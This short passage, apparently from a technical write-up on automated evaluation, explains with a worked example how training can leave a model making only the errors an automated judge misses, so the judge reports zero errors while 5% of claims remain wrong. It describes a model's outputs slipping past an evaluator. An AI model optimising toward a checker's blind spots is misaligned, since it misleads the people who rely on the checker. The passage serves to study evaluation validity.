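Training can also make earlier measurements of the judge out of date. If a model stops making the errors that the judge catches but keeps making the ones it misses, the judge's sensitivity to that model's errors falls. Suppose 10% of a model's claims are contradicted at first, half of them wrong colours that the judge always catches and half wrong counts that it never catches. The judge's sensitivity is 50%. After training removes all the wrong colours, 5% of the claims are still contradicted, but the judge's sensitivity is zero. If the judge raised no false alarms, it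 would report a rate of zero, and correcting that rate with the old sensitivity would still give zero. Only new human labels on the trained model's answers would reveal the remaining errors.
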